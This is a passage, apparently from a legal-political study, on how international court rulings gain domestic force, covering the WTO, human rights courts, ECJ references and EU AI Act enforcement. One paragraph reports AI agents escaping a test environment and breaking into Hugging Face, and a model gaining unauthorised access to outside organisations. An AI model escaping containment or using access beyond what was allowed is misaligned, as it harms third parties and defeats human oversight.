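### GATT and the WTO

WTO law is much closer in subject to the ECJ's early case law, but private parties usually cannot rely on it in domestic courts. In the United States, the 1994 statute that approved the WTO agreements lets only the federal government challenge an American measure for breaching them. In the EU, the ECJ itself imposed the restriction. Léon Van Parys, a Belgian banana importer, challenged the refusal of import licences after the WTO had found the EU's banana rules unlawful and the deadline for changing them had passed. In 2005 the ECJ held that the importer could not rely on the WTO decision.

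The ECJ refused to give WTO law direct effect, although it had insisted on direct effect for EU law. It reasoned that WTO members may negotiate over how to settle a dispute even after a ruling. If European judges enforced WTO law but American judges did not, the EU would lose this freedom while its trading partners kept it. The ECJ had not required such reciprocity inside the EU, where it could expect every national court to apply the same rule.

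A government that wins at the WTO must instead rely on pressure. If the loser does not comply in time, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. In the banana dispute, the United States imposed such tariffs from 1999 on European products worth about 191 million dollars a year. Ecuador, a much larger banana exporter, also received permission to retaliate but never did, probably because a small economy that blocks European imports hurts itself more than it hurts Europe.

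Despite this weak link to domestic courts, the WTO received about eighteen times as many cases a year as the ICJ in the period that Keohane and colleagues studied. One reason is that every WTO member accepts the dispute procedure when it joins, while a state must consent separately to the ICJ's jurisdiction. Exporters also lose money as long as a foreign barrier stays in place, so they keep pressing their governments to sue. The defendant usually risks a limited amount of trade and may be the complainant in the next dispute. ICJ cases more often concern borders or the use of force, where a government may not accept losing on any terms. A tribunal can therefore be widely used without embeddedness if powerful firms can act through their governments.

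One powerful member can also easily damage the system. WTO appeals went to a standing Appellate Body, whose members the organisation appoints by consensus. The United States complained that the body exceeded its powers and blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear a case. The last member left in November 2020, and the body is still not working in 2026. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to the empty body, which stops the panel's report from becoming binding. This gives the losing side something close to the veto it had under GATT. The EU, China, Japan, the United Kingdom and other members have agreed to send appeals against one another to arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them.

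New WTO disputes fell from nearly forty in 2018 to five in 2020. The pandemic and a shift towards unilateral tariffs probably contributed to the fall, as well as the loss of appeals. One government would find it much harder to block the ECJ in this way, because thousands of national judges would still have to apply the ECJ's existing rulings.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

The United Kingdom accepted individual complaints under the European Convention on Human Rights in 1966, but its own courts could not apply the convention directly until the Human Rights Act came into force in October 2000. Comparing its record before and after that date could therefore test the effect of embeddedness.

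Two British disputes show how difficult it is to compare the periods before and after the Human Rights Act made the convention part of domestic law. The government complied faster in the earlier dispute. In September 1999 the Strasbourg court ruled against the dismissal of gay men and lesbians from the armed forces, and the government lifted the ban in January 2000, before the Act took effect. In *Hirst* (2005) the court ruled against a law that barred nearly all convicted prisoners from voting. A Scottish court agreed in 2007 that the law was incompatible with the convention, but governments resisted for more than a decade and then made only small administrative changes, which the other European governments accepted in 2017.

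Embeddedness could still have helped in both periods. The Human Rights Act creates a weak link, because judges who find that a statute breaches the convention can declare the conflict but must still apply the statute. Votes for prisoners were also exceptionally unpopular in Parliament. The comparison also has selection bias, because British courts now settle many of the easier complaints before they reach Strasbourg. A fair test would have to count those domestic cases too.

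### The Inter-American Court of Human Rights

The Inter-American Court orders a wider range of remedies. Besides awarding compensation, it may order a state to change a law, reopen a criminal investigation or cancel a conviction. A single judgment can therefore require action from ministers, legislators, prosecutors and judges, so researchers can compare how different branches of one state respond. Huneeus reports in *Rejecting the Inter-American Court* that more than half of the court's rulings call for action by national courts.

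Huneeus (2011) collected compliance data for *Courts Resisting Courts* and found that national courts evaded the rulings of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights more than any other branch of government did. This contradicts the common assumption that independent national courts improve compliance with human rights law. Executives, which the theory of embeddedness treats as the main obstacle, complied more than judges did.

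Some of the difference may arise because some orders are harder to carry out than others. Punishing soldiers for a killing twenty years earlier is harder than paying a victim, because it requires witnesses, evidence and the cooperation of prosecutors and police. States generally comply more readily with orders to pay than with orders meant to prevent new violations. A low rate of compliance by courts therefore does not by itself show hostility.

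In other cases the hostility is clear. Huneeus examines rulings that the high courts of Argentina, Chile and Venezuela rejected, and Allori later studied resistance by the highest courts of Argentina and the Dominican Republic. In 2011 the Inter-American Court ordered Argentina to cancel a civil judgment against two journalists who had written about President Carlos Menem's private life. Argentina's Supreme Court, which had confirmed the judgment, refused in 2017, saying that the Inter-American Court could not act as a court of appeal above it. It later agreed to note on its judgment that the Inter-American Court had found the judgment incompatible with the American Convention on Human Rights. In 2014, shortly after the Inter-American Court ruled on the expulsion of people of Haitian descent from the Dominican Republic, the Dominican Constitutional Tribunal held that the country had never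 validly accepted the court's jurisdiction.

The Inter-American Court has tried to build a link to national courts through its case law, much as the ECJ did. Since 2006 it has held that national judges must check domestic law against the American Convention as the court interprets it, a doctrine known as conventionality control. IGSD's *Conventionality Control Memorandum* (2026) describes the duty as covering all national authorities and extending to the court's advisory opinions. But the court has no procedure that lets an ordinary national judge refer a question to it while a case is pending. It often addresses national judges only after they have decided a case, in a judgment finding that they were wrong.

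The doctrine has also taken hold unevenly. Huneeus (2016), in *Constitutional Lawyers and the Inter-American Court's Varied Authority*, reports that every state under the court's jurisdiction takes at least some meaningful steps to comply, and that even Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela occasionally paid victims. In some countries but not others, the court's judgments also guide cases unrelated to the original dispute. All these countries have the same convention and the same judges in Costa Rica, so the explanation for the difference must lie largely within the countries themselves. Huneeus gives constitutional lawyers an important part in it.

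### Whether a reference procedure is enough

The Central American Court shows that a reference procedure can exist for decades with almost no effect, even when its answers are binding. The procedure needs people who repeatedly bring suitable cases. In the Andes, these were firms that wanted trademarks and the lawyers they paid. Most trademark disputes also began with an agency's decision, so the agency that had to apply the answer was already part of the case.

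Willing agencies can partly make up for weak courts. Andean judges had little independence, so Keohane and colleagues would have expected little from a link to them. The Tribunal nevertheless changed how agencies handled trademarks and patents. But its influence stayed within that field and depended on governments mostly leaving the agencies alone.

Judicial independence helps enforcement less reliably than the theory assumes. Independent judges can enforce an international ruling that ministers dislike, but they can also reject one that ministers would accept, as the Texas courts did. A supreme court has most reason to resist when the ruling corrects its own judgment. A reference reduces this problem because the international court rules before the national judge has taken a position and leaves the final decision to her.

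The Andean record on patents counts against a strict version of Posner and Yoo's view that the ECJ's success depends on political union. But neither the Andean nor the Central American court has covered nearly as many subjects as the ECJ. The EFTA Court covers much of the same law as the ECJ, but most of that law comes from the EU. Political union may therefore matter less for whether a particular ruling takes effect than for how many areas of law have clear common rules and people who want to enforce them.

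## National courts that do not refer or do not follow

Even in the EU, the link to domestic enforcement fails when a national court decides a doubtful point of EU law without referring it to the ECJ, or refers it and then rejects the ruling. Open rejection is rare and attracts much attention, while failures to refer attract very little because the ECJ's statistics omit cases that are never referred.

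### When a top court need not refer

The exceptions to a top court's duty to refer come from a dispute over wool. Italian textile firms had paid a health inspection levy of 700 lire on every 100 kilograms of wool they imported, and argued that a European regulation on animal products prohibited the levy. The Ministry of Health replied that the regulation obviously did not cover wool, so the Court of Cassation had no need to consult the ECJ. The Court of Cassation then asked the ECJ whether an obvious answer released it from the duty to refer.

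The Court of Justice's *C.I.L.F.I.T. v Ministry of Health* (1982) records the arguments. The firms warned that supreme courts with this discretion might distort the way European and national law fitted together. The Italian and Danish governments and the Commission all wanted some discretion. The ECJ agreed with them and held that a top court need not refer a question if:

- the answer could not affect the outcome of the case;
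- the ECJ has already settled the point; or
- the correct application of EU law is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt, which lawyers call *acte clair*.

The ECJ attached strict conditions to *acte clair*. The judge must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the ECJ and to the courts of the other member states. She has to compare the rule's different language versions, of which there were seven in 1982 and are now 24. She must also remember that a term may have a special meaning in EU law, and read the rule in the light of EU law as a whole. Taken literally, the conditions would almost never allow a court to rely on *acte clair*, and the Commission predicted that there would be very few legitimate refusals to refer.

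The ECJ's research department later surveyed the top courts of all 28 member states. Its report, *Application of the Cilfit case-law by national courts or tribunals* (2019), found no member state whose courts systematically checked the conditions. Courts that compared language versions usually looked at only a few, often English, French and German. Lithuania's Supreme Court once compared nearly all of them, but only to settle whether a provision should read "and" or "or". Several courts called a point obvious although their own judges disagreed about it. The UK Supreme Court once decided a point itself because the case was urgent, although it admitted that the point was not clear.

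The survey concludes that many top courts use their discretion generously, but it does not measure how often they got EU law wrong. Many refusals are surely harmless, and the ECJ could not cope if top courts sent it every easy question. But a confident judgment reads much the same whether it is right or wrong, so a court that prefers its own reading of EU law can usually follow it without openly defying the ECJ.

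### The duty to explain a refusal

In 2021 the ECJ kept the three exceptions but required top courts to show in their judgments which one applied (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit*, 2021). A Dutch case soon tested how much those courts had to explain. The Netherlands had refused a residence permit to A.M., a Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children, because he already held a permit in Spain. The Dutch Council of State thought that existing ECJ rulings answered his appeal and planned to dismiss it with a standard paragraph, as Dutch immigration law allows.

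According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Case C-767/23 [Remling]* (2026), the Council of State's immigration chamber gave 11,047 judgments on the merits between 2020 and 2023, 85 per cent of them with only summary reasons. The chamber told the ECJ that explaining every refusal to refer would take a lot of time. In March 2026 the ECJ ruled that the chamber must still give specific reasons for not referring, even if nobody had requested a reference, as long as a party had relied on EU law. A sentence or two may be enough if the question is irrelevant, and a citation may be enough if the ECJ has already answered an identical one. A court that relies on *acte clair* usually has to say more. A court may also adopt the lower court's reasons if these deal with the point.

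Many of the appeals counted in the Dutch figure may have raised no arguable point of EU law, so the figure does not mean that the Council of State wrongly refused thousands of references. But outsiders could not tell from the judgments which appeals raised one.

Written reasons also make a refusal easier to challenge in national courts. The 2019 survey lists several states, including Germany, Spain and Slovenia, whose constitutional courts may treat an arbitrary or unexplained refusal as a breach of constitutional rights. A few of these courts have told an ordinary court to make a reference. The European Court of Human Rights examines refusals too. Germany lost a case there because its courts had not explained a refusal, according to SUD.UA's *If a national court refuses to refer to the EU Court* (2026).

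Sweden's experience suggests that a duty to give reasons for not referring cases does not achieve much by itself. Its parliament introduced one in 2006, partly because critics said the Supreme Court systematically failed to refer cases. The survey found that Swedish courts were still somewhat reluctant to refer cases and to explain why they had not.

### Questions the ECJ will not answer

Sometimes the national court wants an answer and the ECJ refuses to give one, as it did in November 2026 in the Maltese gambling case. The ECJ does not give opinions on hypothetical questions, so a question must have a real and concrete link to the dispute. According to the ECJ, Austrian law does not make a legal adviser liable if her opinion was at least reasonably defensible when she gave it. Whether the adviser had been careful did not depend on whether she was right about the Maltese law, so the Vienna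 court did not need to know whether that law was lawful.

The reasoning is persuasive, but it leaves the gamblers who won judgments in Austria without an answer. Maltese courts decide whether to enforce those judgments in Malta, so they are best placed to refer a question about the Maltese law, but at least one has applied the law without referring one. Judges in one country can thus delay an answer that matters mainly to people in another. Unless a Maltese judge refers the question or another dispute really depends on it, the gamblers need the Commission or another member state to sue Malta.

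The filter also limits lawyers who construct a dispute to test a law. In *Foglia v Novello* (1980) an Italian wine merchant and his customer drafted their contract so that an Italian court would have to consider whether a French tax was lawful. The ECJ declined to answer because the two did not really disagree. Costa's refusal to pay his electricity bill was almost as contrived, but the ECJ was less selective in 1964.

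### Damages when a top court gets it wrong

Nobody can appeal to the ECJ against a top court's refusal to refer, but since *Köbler* (2003) the injured party has been able to sue the state for damages. Gerhard Köbler, a professor at Innsbruck, claimed a long-service supplement that Austria paid only for years spent at Austrian universities. The Supreme Administrative Court referred his case, withdrew the reference after the ECJ pointed it to a recent ruling, and then rejected his claim. When Köbler sued Austria, the ECJ held that a state can owe damages for a decision of its top court under three conditions: the rule the court broke must be intended to give individuals rights, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the loss. A court's breach is serious enough only if it is manifest. Köbler lost because the ECJ found that the Austrian court had misread ECJ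 case law but that the breach was not manifest.

Two judgments of 8 September 2026 deal with the role of a failure to refer in such claims. In one, a Romanian farmer had applied for aid on 264.71 hectares. The authorities accepted only 180.62 hectares as eligible and rejected the application, and in 2012 the Bucharest Court of Appeal upheld the rejection without referring a question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the Court of Justice, a failure to refer cannot by itself make the state liable. The national court of last instance must also have broken another rule that gives individuals rights, and the rule on measuring farmland exists to protect the EU's finances rather than to give individuals rights.

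The other judgment concerned workers whom the Portuguese airline Air Atlantis dismissed when it closed in 1993. They argued that the national carrier, TAP, had taken over part of the business and therefore had to employ them. The Portuguese Supreme Court rejected their claim in 2009 without referring it to the ECJ. When they sued the state, a Lisbon court referred the case to the ECJ, which ruled in 2015 that the business had been transferred and that the Supreme Court should have made a reference. The Portuguese courts dismissed the damages claim anyway, partly because the ECJ had relied on case law from after 2009. On a further appeal, the Supreme Court made its own reference.

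In its 2026 answer, the ECJ named three factors that pointed to a sufficiently serious breach. Its case law had made the correct result apparent by 2009, the Supreme Court had departed from that case law without making a reference, and the Supreme Court must have known that a reference about the same method of analysis was pending before the ECJ. A wrongful failure to refer therefore counts as evidence of how serious the breach was. The ECJ left the Supreme Court to decide whether its own 2009 judgment met the test and had caused the loss suffered by the workers, who had not yet won damages 33 years after their dismissal.

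When a state pays damages for its judges' refusal to refer a case, it uses public money, so the judges may hardly notice. Italy allows claims that can reach judges personally. In a dispute over a fuel warehouse, the Italian Council of State referred the same case to the ECJ twice, although it believed that the Italian rules complied with EU law. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) reports that the Italian judges might have faced personal liability if they had refused. The ECJ replied that judges who give reasons for not referring cannot be liable merely because they refused, and that personal liability must be limited to exceptional cases, such as arbitrary conduct. Threatening judges with liability can produce more references, but judges may make the additional ones mainly to protect themselves, and a government could use the same threats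 to influence judgments.

### The German Constitutional Court and the central bank

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had claimed for decades that it could reject an EU act that clearly exceeded the powers Germany had given the EU. It first rejected one on 5 May 2020, in a case about bond purchases by the European Central Bank (ECB). The ECB had bought about two trillion euros of public-sector bonds since 2015, and a group of Germans complained that it had gone beyond monetary policy into economic policy. The Constitutional Court referred the case to the ECJ, which upheld the programme in *Weiss* (2018).

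The German judges voted seven to one not to follow that ruling. They found the ECJ's review of the programme incomprehensible because it had not required the ECB to weigh the effects on savers, house prices and the wider economy, and they concluded that the ruling did not bind Germany. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop taking part in the programme unless the ECB showed within three months that it was proportionate.

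The ECB released documents explaining its assessment, the German parliament accepted them in July 2020, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds under the programme. In 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected applications to enforce its judgment more strictly. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany that June and closed them in December, after the government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law and promised to do what it could to prevent another such conflict. The promise has limited value, because the government cannot instruct the Constitutional Court, which has not withdrawn its claim that it can review ECJ rulings.

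Keohane and colleagues describe independent judges holding a reluctant government to European law. In the German case, the judges rebelled, while the government, parliament and central bank wanted the European programme to continue. The dispute ended without lasting damage because the Constitutional Court had demanded an explanation that the ECB could easily give, and the other German institutions were willing to accept it.

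Other top courts had already refused to follow the ECJ. The Czech Constitutional Court rejected one of its rulings in 2012, in a dispute about pensions from the former Czechoslovakia. The Danish Supreme Court asked the ECJ in 2014 about age discrimination in severance pay. In 2016 it applied the Danish statute even though the statute conflicted with the ECJ's answer, holding that Denmark's EU accession law did not allow it to set the statute aside. Both refusals had a narrow effect, but they show that a national court accepts the primacy of EU law only as far as it thinks its own constitution permits.

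### The Polish Constitutional Tribunal

The German court reached its decision independently of the government. In Poland, the ruling party, Law and Justice, had gained influence over the tribunal before it ruled. In December 2015 the party's majority in parliament elected three judges to seats that the previous parliament had already filled, and a year later the president appointed Julia Przyłębska to lead the tribunal after an irregular selection. Critics said that the party then effectively controlled the tribunal, according to ČT24's *Polský ústavní soud není nezávislý a nestranný, uvedl Soudní dvůr EU*.

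On 14 July 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the country did not have to follow the ECJ's interim orders about the organisation of its courts. On 7 October it held that several articles of the EU treaty, as the ECJ interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution. The prime minister had asked for the October ruling, and his government could then present its refusal to comply as obedience to the constitution. When a government has captured its country's top court, a link to domestic courts can give it legal cover for defying the ECJ.

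Lower courts could not easily make up for this. Paweł Juszczyszyn, a judge in Olsztyn, relied on an ECJ ruling in 2019 to demand documents about how parliament had chosen the council that nominates judges. The Supreme Court's new disciplinary chamber suspended him for more than two years. The EU could no longer rely on Polish judges to apply ECJ rulings, so it turned to financial pressure on the government. In October 2021 the ECJ ordered Poland to pay a million euros a day until it suspended the chamber's work, and the EU withheld funds. Parliament replaced the chamber in 2022.

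The Commission also sued Poland over the tribunal's two rulings. By the time the ECJ ruled on 18 December 2025, voters had replaced the government, and the new one under Donald Tusk had admitted the breaches (Magyar Hírlap, *Döntött az EU bírósága*, 2025). The ECJ held that Poland had breached the primacy of EU law and the binding effect of ECJ judgments. It also held that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because of how its president and three of its judges had taken office (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Rule of law*, 2025). *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026) summarises the judgment as saying that a constitutional court cannot override primacy by appealing to constitutional identity or by finding that the EU exceeded its powers. The German court had argued in 2020 that the EU had exceeded its powers. Hungary's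 minister for EU affairs called the ECJ's judgment a "constitutional coup".

Poland still has no working tribunal despite the ruling. УНІАН's *Єврокомісія озвучила свою позицію щодо конституційної кризи в Польщі* reports that parliament elected six new judges in March 2026, but President Karol Nawrocki, an ally of Law and Justice, swore in only two. The other four took their oaths in parliament, and the tribunal's leaders refused to recognise them. In May the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland not to obstruct the new judges. On 30 October one of the judges elected by the new majority suspended the tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, and his deputy, and protesters clashed with police outside the building.

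In early November the eight judges the current majority had elected planned to meet without Święczkowski's approval, but they needed ten of the fifteen judges for a quorum, according to UA.News' *Eight Polish Constitutional Tribunal judges plan meeting*. Antena 3's *„Ne confruntăm cu Armaghedonul”. Polonia riscă să plătească milioane de euro* reported that by late November the conflict had effectively paralysed the tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights had also resumed work on about 1,600 complaints about the earlier government's changes to the courts. The government accepts the ECJ's judgment but cannot carry it out because the president and the tribunal's former leaders do not cooperate.

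### A Hungarian judge and his reference

In July 2019 Csaba Vasvári, a judge in Budapest, was trying a Swedish citizen for a firearms offence. He asked the ECJ about the quality of interpretation for defendants who do not speak Hungarian, and about how Hungary appointed court presidents and paid its judges. The prosecutor general challenged the reference before Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, which declared it unlawful on the ground that the questions were not relevant to the trial. The Kúria left the reference in place. The head of a higher Budapest court opened disciplinary proceedings against Vasvári but withdrew them a few weeks later.

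In November 2021 the ECJ ruled in Case C-564/19 that a supreme court may not declare a lower court's reference unlawful because it considers the questions irrelevant to the case, and that the lower court must disregard such a decision. It also held that a state may not discipline a judge for making a reference. Even disciplinary proceedings that lead to no penalty can discourage other judges from making references. The ECJ found the questions about appointments and pay inadmissible because Vasvári did not need the answers to decide the criminal case. It therefore partly agreed with the Kúria about relevance, but held that only the ECJ could reject a reference.

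In 2023 Hungary removed the Kúria's power to review references, as part of a package of judicial changes that the EU required before it would release funds. As in Poland, the government seems to have responded more to the money than to the ruling.

### Obeying in a single case

A government can also lose in its own courts, comply in that case and continue as before with everyone else in the same position. In *Justice Contained* (2002), the political scientist Lisa Conant argues that governments often contain the ECJ's rulings this way. She argues that general practice changes only when organised groups or public institutions push for it through further lawsuits and political pressure.

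Other national courts must follow the ruling too, but officials lose only the cases that people bring. Suppose a ministry wrongly withholds 200 euros from each of many people, and every lawsuit it loses costs it another 800 euros in fees. If a share *s* of those people sue, containment (paying only those who sue) costs the ministry 1,000 × *s* euros per affected person, while changing its practice costs 200. Containment is cheaper if fewer than 20 per cent sue, and hardly anyone sues alone over 200 euros. A trade union that finances hundreds of claims raises *s*, and the prospect of damages raises the cost of each defeat. Ministries also care about publicity and their standing with judges.

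Public-service jobs fit Conant's argument well. The ECJ held in 1980 that member states could reserve posts for their own citizens only if the work involved exercising public authority or safeguarding the state's general interests. Many administrations went on excluding foreigners from ordinary jobs in schools, hospitals and railways. The Commission began a campaign against this in 1988, and in 1996 the ECJ ruled against Belgium, Greece and Luxembourg on much the same point. Those who stood to gain were scattered jobseekers, many of whom lived abroad and had no organisation to represent them.

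Telecommunications changed much faster, where the beneficiaries included large companies with the money to sue and lobby, supported by the Commission. But new technology was also leading governments to see state telephone monopolies as a burden, which weakens this comparison as evidence. The dispute over medical treatment abroad after *Kohll* and *Decker* isolates the effect of litigation somewhat better, since governments gave way only after repeated court defeats. In the Andes, trademark agencies that applied each new ruling to other files achieved a similar result without every applicant having to sue.

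## Regulators and courts as channels for rulings on AI

National courts can ask the ECJ how EU law applies to an AI model's answers, as a Hungarian court did in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25), the first generative AI case to reach the ECJ. The European Commission has had power since August 2026 to enforce EU rules against the developers of the most capable models. An AI interpreter could use either channel, but only if a law gave its rulings effect.

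### Like Company v Google

Like Company, which publishes news websites in Hungary, sued Google Ireland after Google's chatbot Gemini gave a user a detailed summary of one of the company's articles, about a Hungarian singer's plan to introduce dolphins to Lake Balaton. Mondaq's *CJEU To Rule On AI Chatbots And Copyright In Landmark Case* sets out the arguments. Like Company says that such answers copy its work and replace visits to its websites, which depend on advertising. Google says that Gemini does not store articles and that any similarity is incidental or a hallucination, meaning the model made it up.

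A regional court in Budapest decided to refer the case in March 2025, and its request reached Luxembourg on 3 April, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025). In two of its four questions, the Budapest court asked whether training a model on news articles counts as copying them, and whether an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, allows it. In the other two, it asked whether the chatbot's answers infringe the publisher's rights. Gemini often looks up web pages to answer a question, so an article can appear in an answer even if the model never trained on it.

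Before the ECJ decides an important case, one of its Advocates General advises the judges in a published opinion. On 3 November, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised them to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. It added that training is not an online use of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. It considered the questions about Gemini's answers admissible because Gemini had presumably used the articles to respond to users.

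Szpunar discussed training anyway, but stressed that some of his views on it were provisional. The Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles* summarises his position. The text and data mining exception generally allows developers to train on protected work unless the owner has opted out. A chatbot's answer may infringe the publisher's right to control copying if the chatbot got past a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if the answer recognisably reuses so much of the article's wording that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still report the facts in the article. The provider is responsible if its business model depends on such copying or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

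A reference can therefore reach an AI company's conduct only if a claimant can connect that conduct to her own dispute. Anyone can save a chatbot's answer and show it to a judge, but outsiders rarely know what a developer used for training. In the European Publishers Council's *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), its director, Angela Mills Wade, asks how publishers can enforce their rights without this information. If the ECJ follows Szpunar, another publisher could still raise the training questions, but it would need evidence that a developer had used its articles.

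The opinion does not bind the ECJ, but the court follows most such opinions (Landauro and Foo, 2026, *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*). Landauro and Foo expected a judgment in the coming months, and the tracking service Digital Policy Alert lists the case as under deliberation. The European Copyright Society, a group of scholars, has urged the judges to be cautious because it considers the reference "factually murky".

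The opinion alone came nineteen months after the court received the questions. The claim concerns answers Gemini gave between June 2023 and May 2024, and Google has replaced the underlying models several times since then. A ruling could still be useful because it would cover a practice, whatever the model version. If Google lost, it could probably comply without retraining the model, by changing which pages Gemini retrieves and how closely its answers follow them. A dispute about one publisher's articles could produce a rule for every chatbot in the EU, just as the dispute about a liqueur in *Cassis de Dijon* produced a rule that reached well beyond that product.

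### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's 2024 AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and underlie many products. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The European Commission's AI Office has enforced these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

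*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office can increase the pressure on a developer. It starts by requesting documents. If these are not enough, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

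The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also applies this limit to developers that ignore a request or refuse access, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the same figure. Christoph instead gives a lower limit of 1 per cent or 7.5 million euros for these breaches.

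The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler, whose firm represents some of the developers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training content. Mondaq counts more than 30 of these companies, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, spoke of about 20 in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The summaries could give publishers some of the evidence that was missing in *Like Company*.

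The AI Office paid closer attention to two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 6 November it asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said investigations were a possible next step.

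In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It is unclear whether the Act would allow this for the summer's incidents, because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall under this exemption (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The argument would be weaker for a model that was already on sale when the developer tested it.

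The EU courts would have the final say on such a question. A developer can challenge a Commission decision before the General Court within two months and appeal to the ECJ on points of law. The judges can annul a decision that misreads the Act or lacks evidence, and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The decision stays in force during a challenge unless the judges suspend it. But a company can generally challenge only an act that changes its legal position. If the Commission only asks questions or negotiates, judges may never consider what the exemption means.

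The European Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on large online platforms, suggests it will negotiate often. It has enforced that law since 2023 and provisionally found breaches in 20 cases, but has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after their owner, Meta, made concessions. The Commission replies to critics that its decisions must hold up in court and that it wants better services more than fines. A settlement can change a product sooner than years of litigation would, but the Commission and the company then decide together how much the rule requires.

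### How an outside body's reading could gain legal force

No country can simply hand the interpretation of the AI Act to an AI interpreter, because the ECJ insists on final authority over the meaning of EU law. In 1991 it rejected a plan for a joint court for the European Economic Area partly for this reason, and the governments then set up the more limited EFTA Court. Since the 1950s it has also held that EU institutions may not delegate wide discretion to outside bodies. An EU institution would therefore have to adopt an interpreter's reading of an EU rule, and the EU courts could still overrule it.

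The European Commission could adopt such a reading most easily in its guidelines. It has published guidelines on the AI practices that the Act bans, with legal explanations and practical examples, according to its *AI Act* page. Guidelines do not bind judges, but they influence companies' behaviour, national courts consider them, and the Commission needs a good reason to depart from them in a particular case. If the interpreter ruled on a disputed example, officials could choose whether to add it to the next edition.

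Codes of practice have somewhat more legal effect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed a code for general-purpose models, and signatories can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. If the code required them to follow the interpreter's rulings, a signatory that ignored one could no longer rely on the code on that point, though it could still try to show compliance in another way. A developer can also decline to sign, as Meta had when Christoph wrote in May 2026, although the Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information.

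A text written by a private organisation can acquire legal force, as some technical standards do in the EU. The Commission asks European standards bodies to write them, and once it publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, courts and regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier over stone filling that had damaged a youth centre in Dublin. When the Irish Supreme Court asked the ECJ about the European standard for such stone, the ECJ held that it could interpret the standard because it formed part of EU law, even though a private body had written it.

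But standards take years to write, and laws usually refer to a particular edition of a standard. An interpreter's later ruling would have no legal effect until the standards body revised the text and the Commission published the new reference. A legislature could avoid the delay by requiring developers to follow all future rulings, but that would let the interpreter change the law without a vote, and courts might well object.

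Licence conditions would create the strongest link. The AI Act does not require a licence to sell a general-purpose model, but a country that introduced one could require the holder to follow the interpreter's rulings. The regulator would then have to prove only that a ruling existed and that the developer had not followed it. It would need smaller penalties for most breaches, because revoking the licence of a model that hospitals and banks use every day would be drastic. If a developer offered commitments and the Commission made them binding, they could work like a licence condition for that developer.

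### Private claims

Individuals and organisations, as well as regulators, can act to enforce some parts of the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A separate EU law on collective lawsuits covers the AI Act, so recognised consumer organisations can ask a court to stop a breach that harms consumers. They can bring cases that would cost one person far more than she could hope to recover.

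The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused her harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If she presents a plausible case, the judge can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The judge must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, or if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

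Under this directive, an interpreter's ruling could matter even if no regulator acted. If a value floor were a mandatory safety requirement and a judge accepted the interpreter's reading of it, a breach would shift the burden of proof to the developer. If the floor were not law, the ruling could still help show how much safety people are entitled to expect from an AI product, but the judge would be free to give it little weight.

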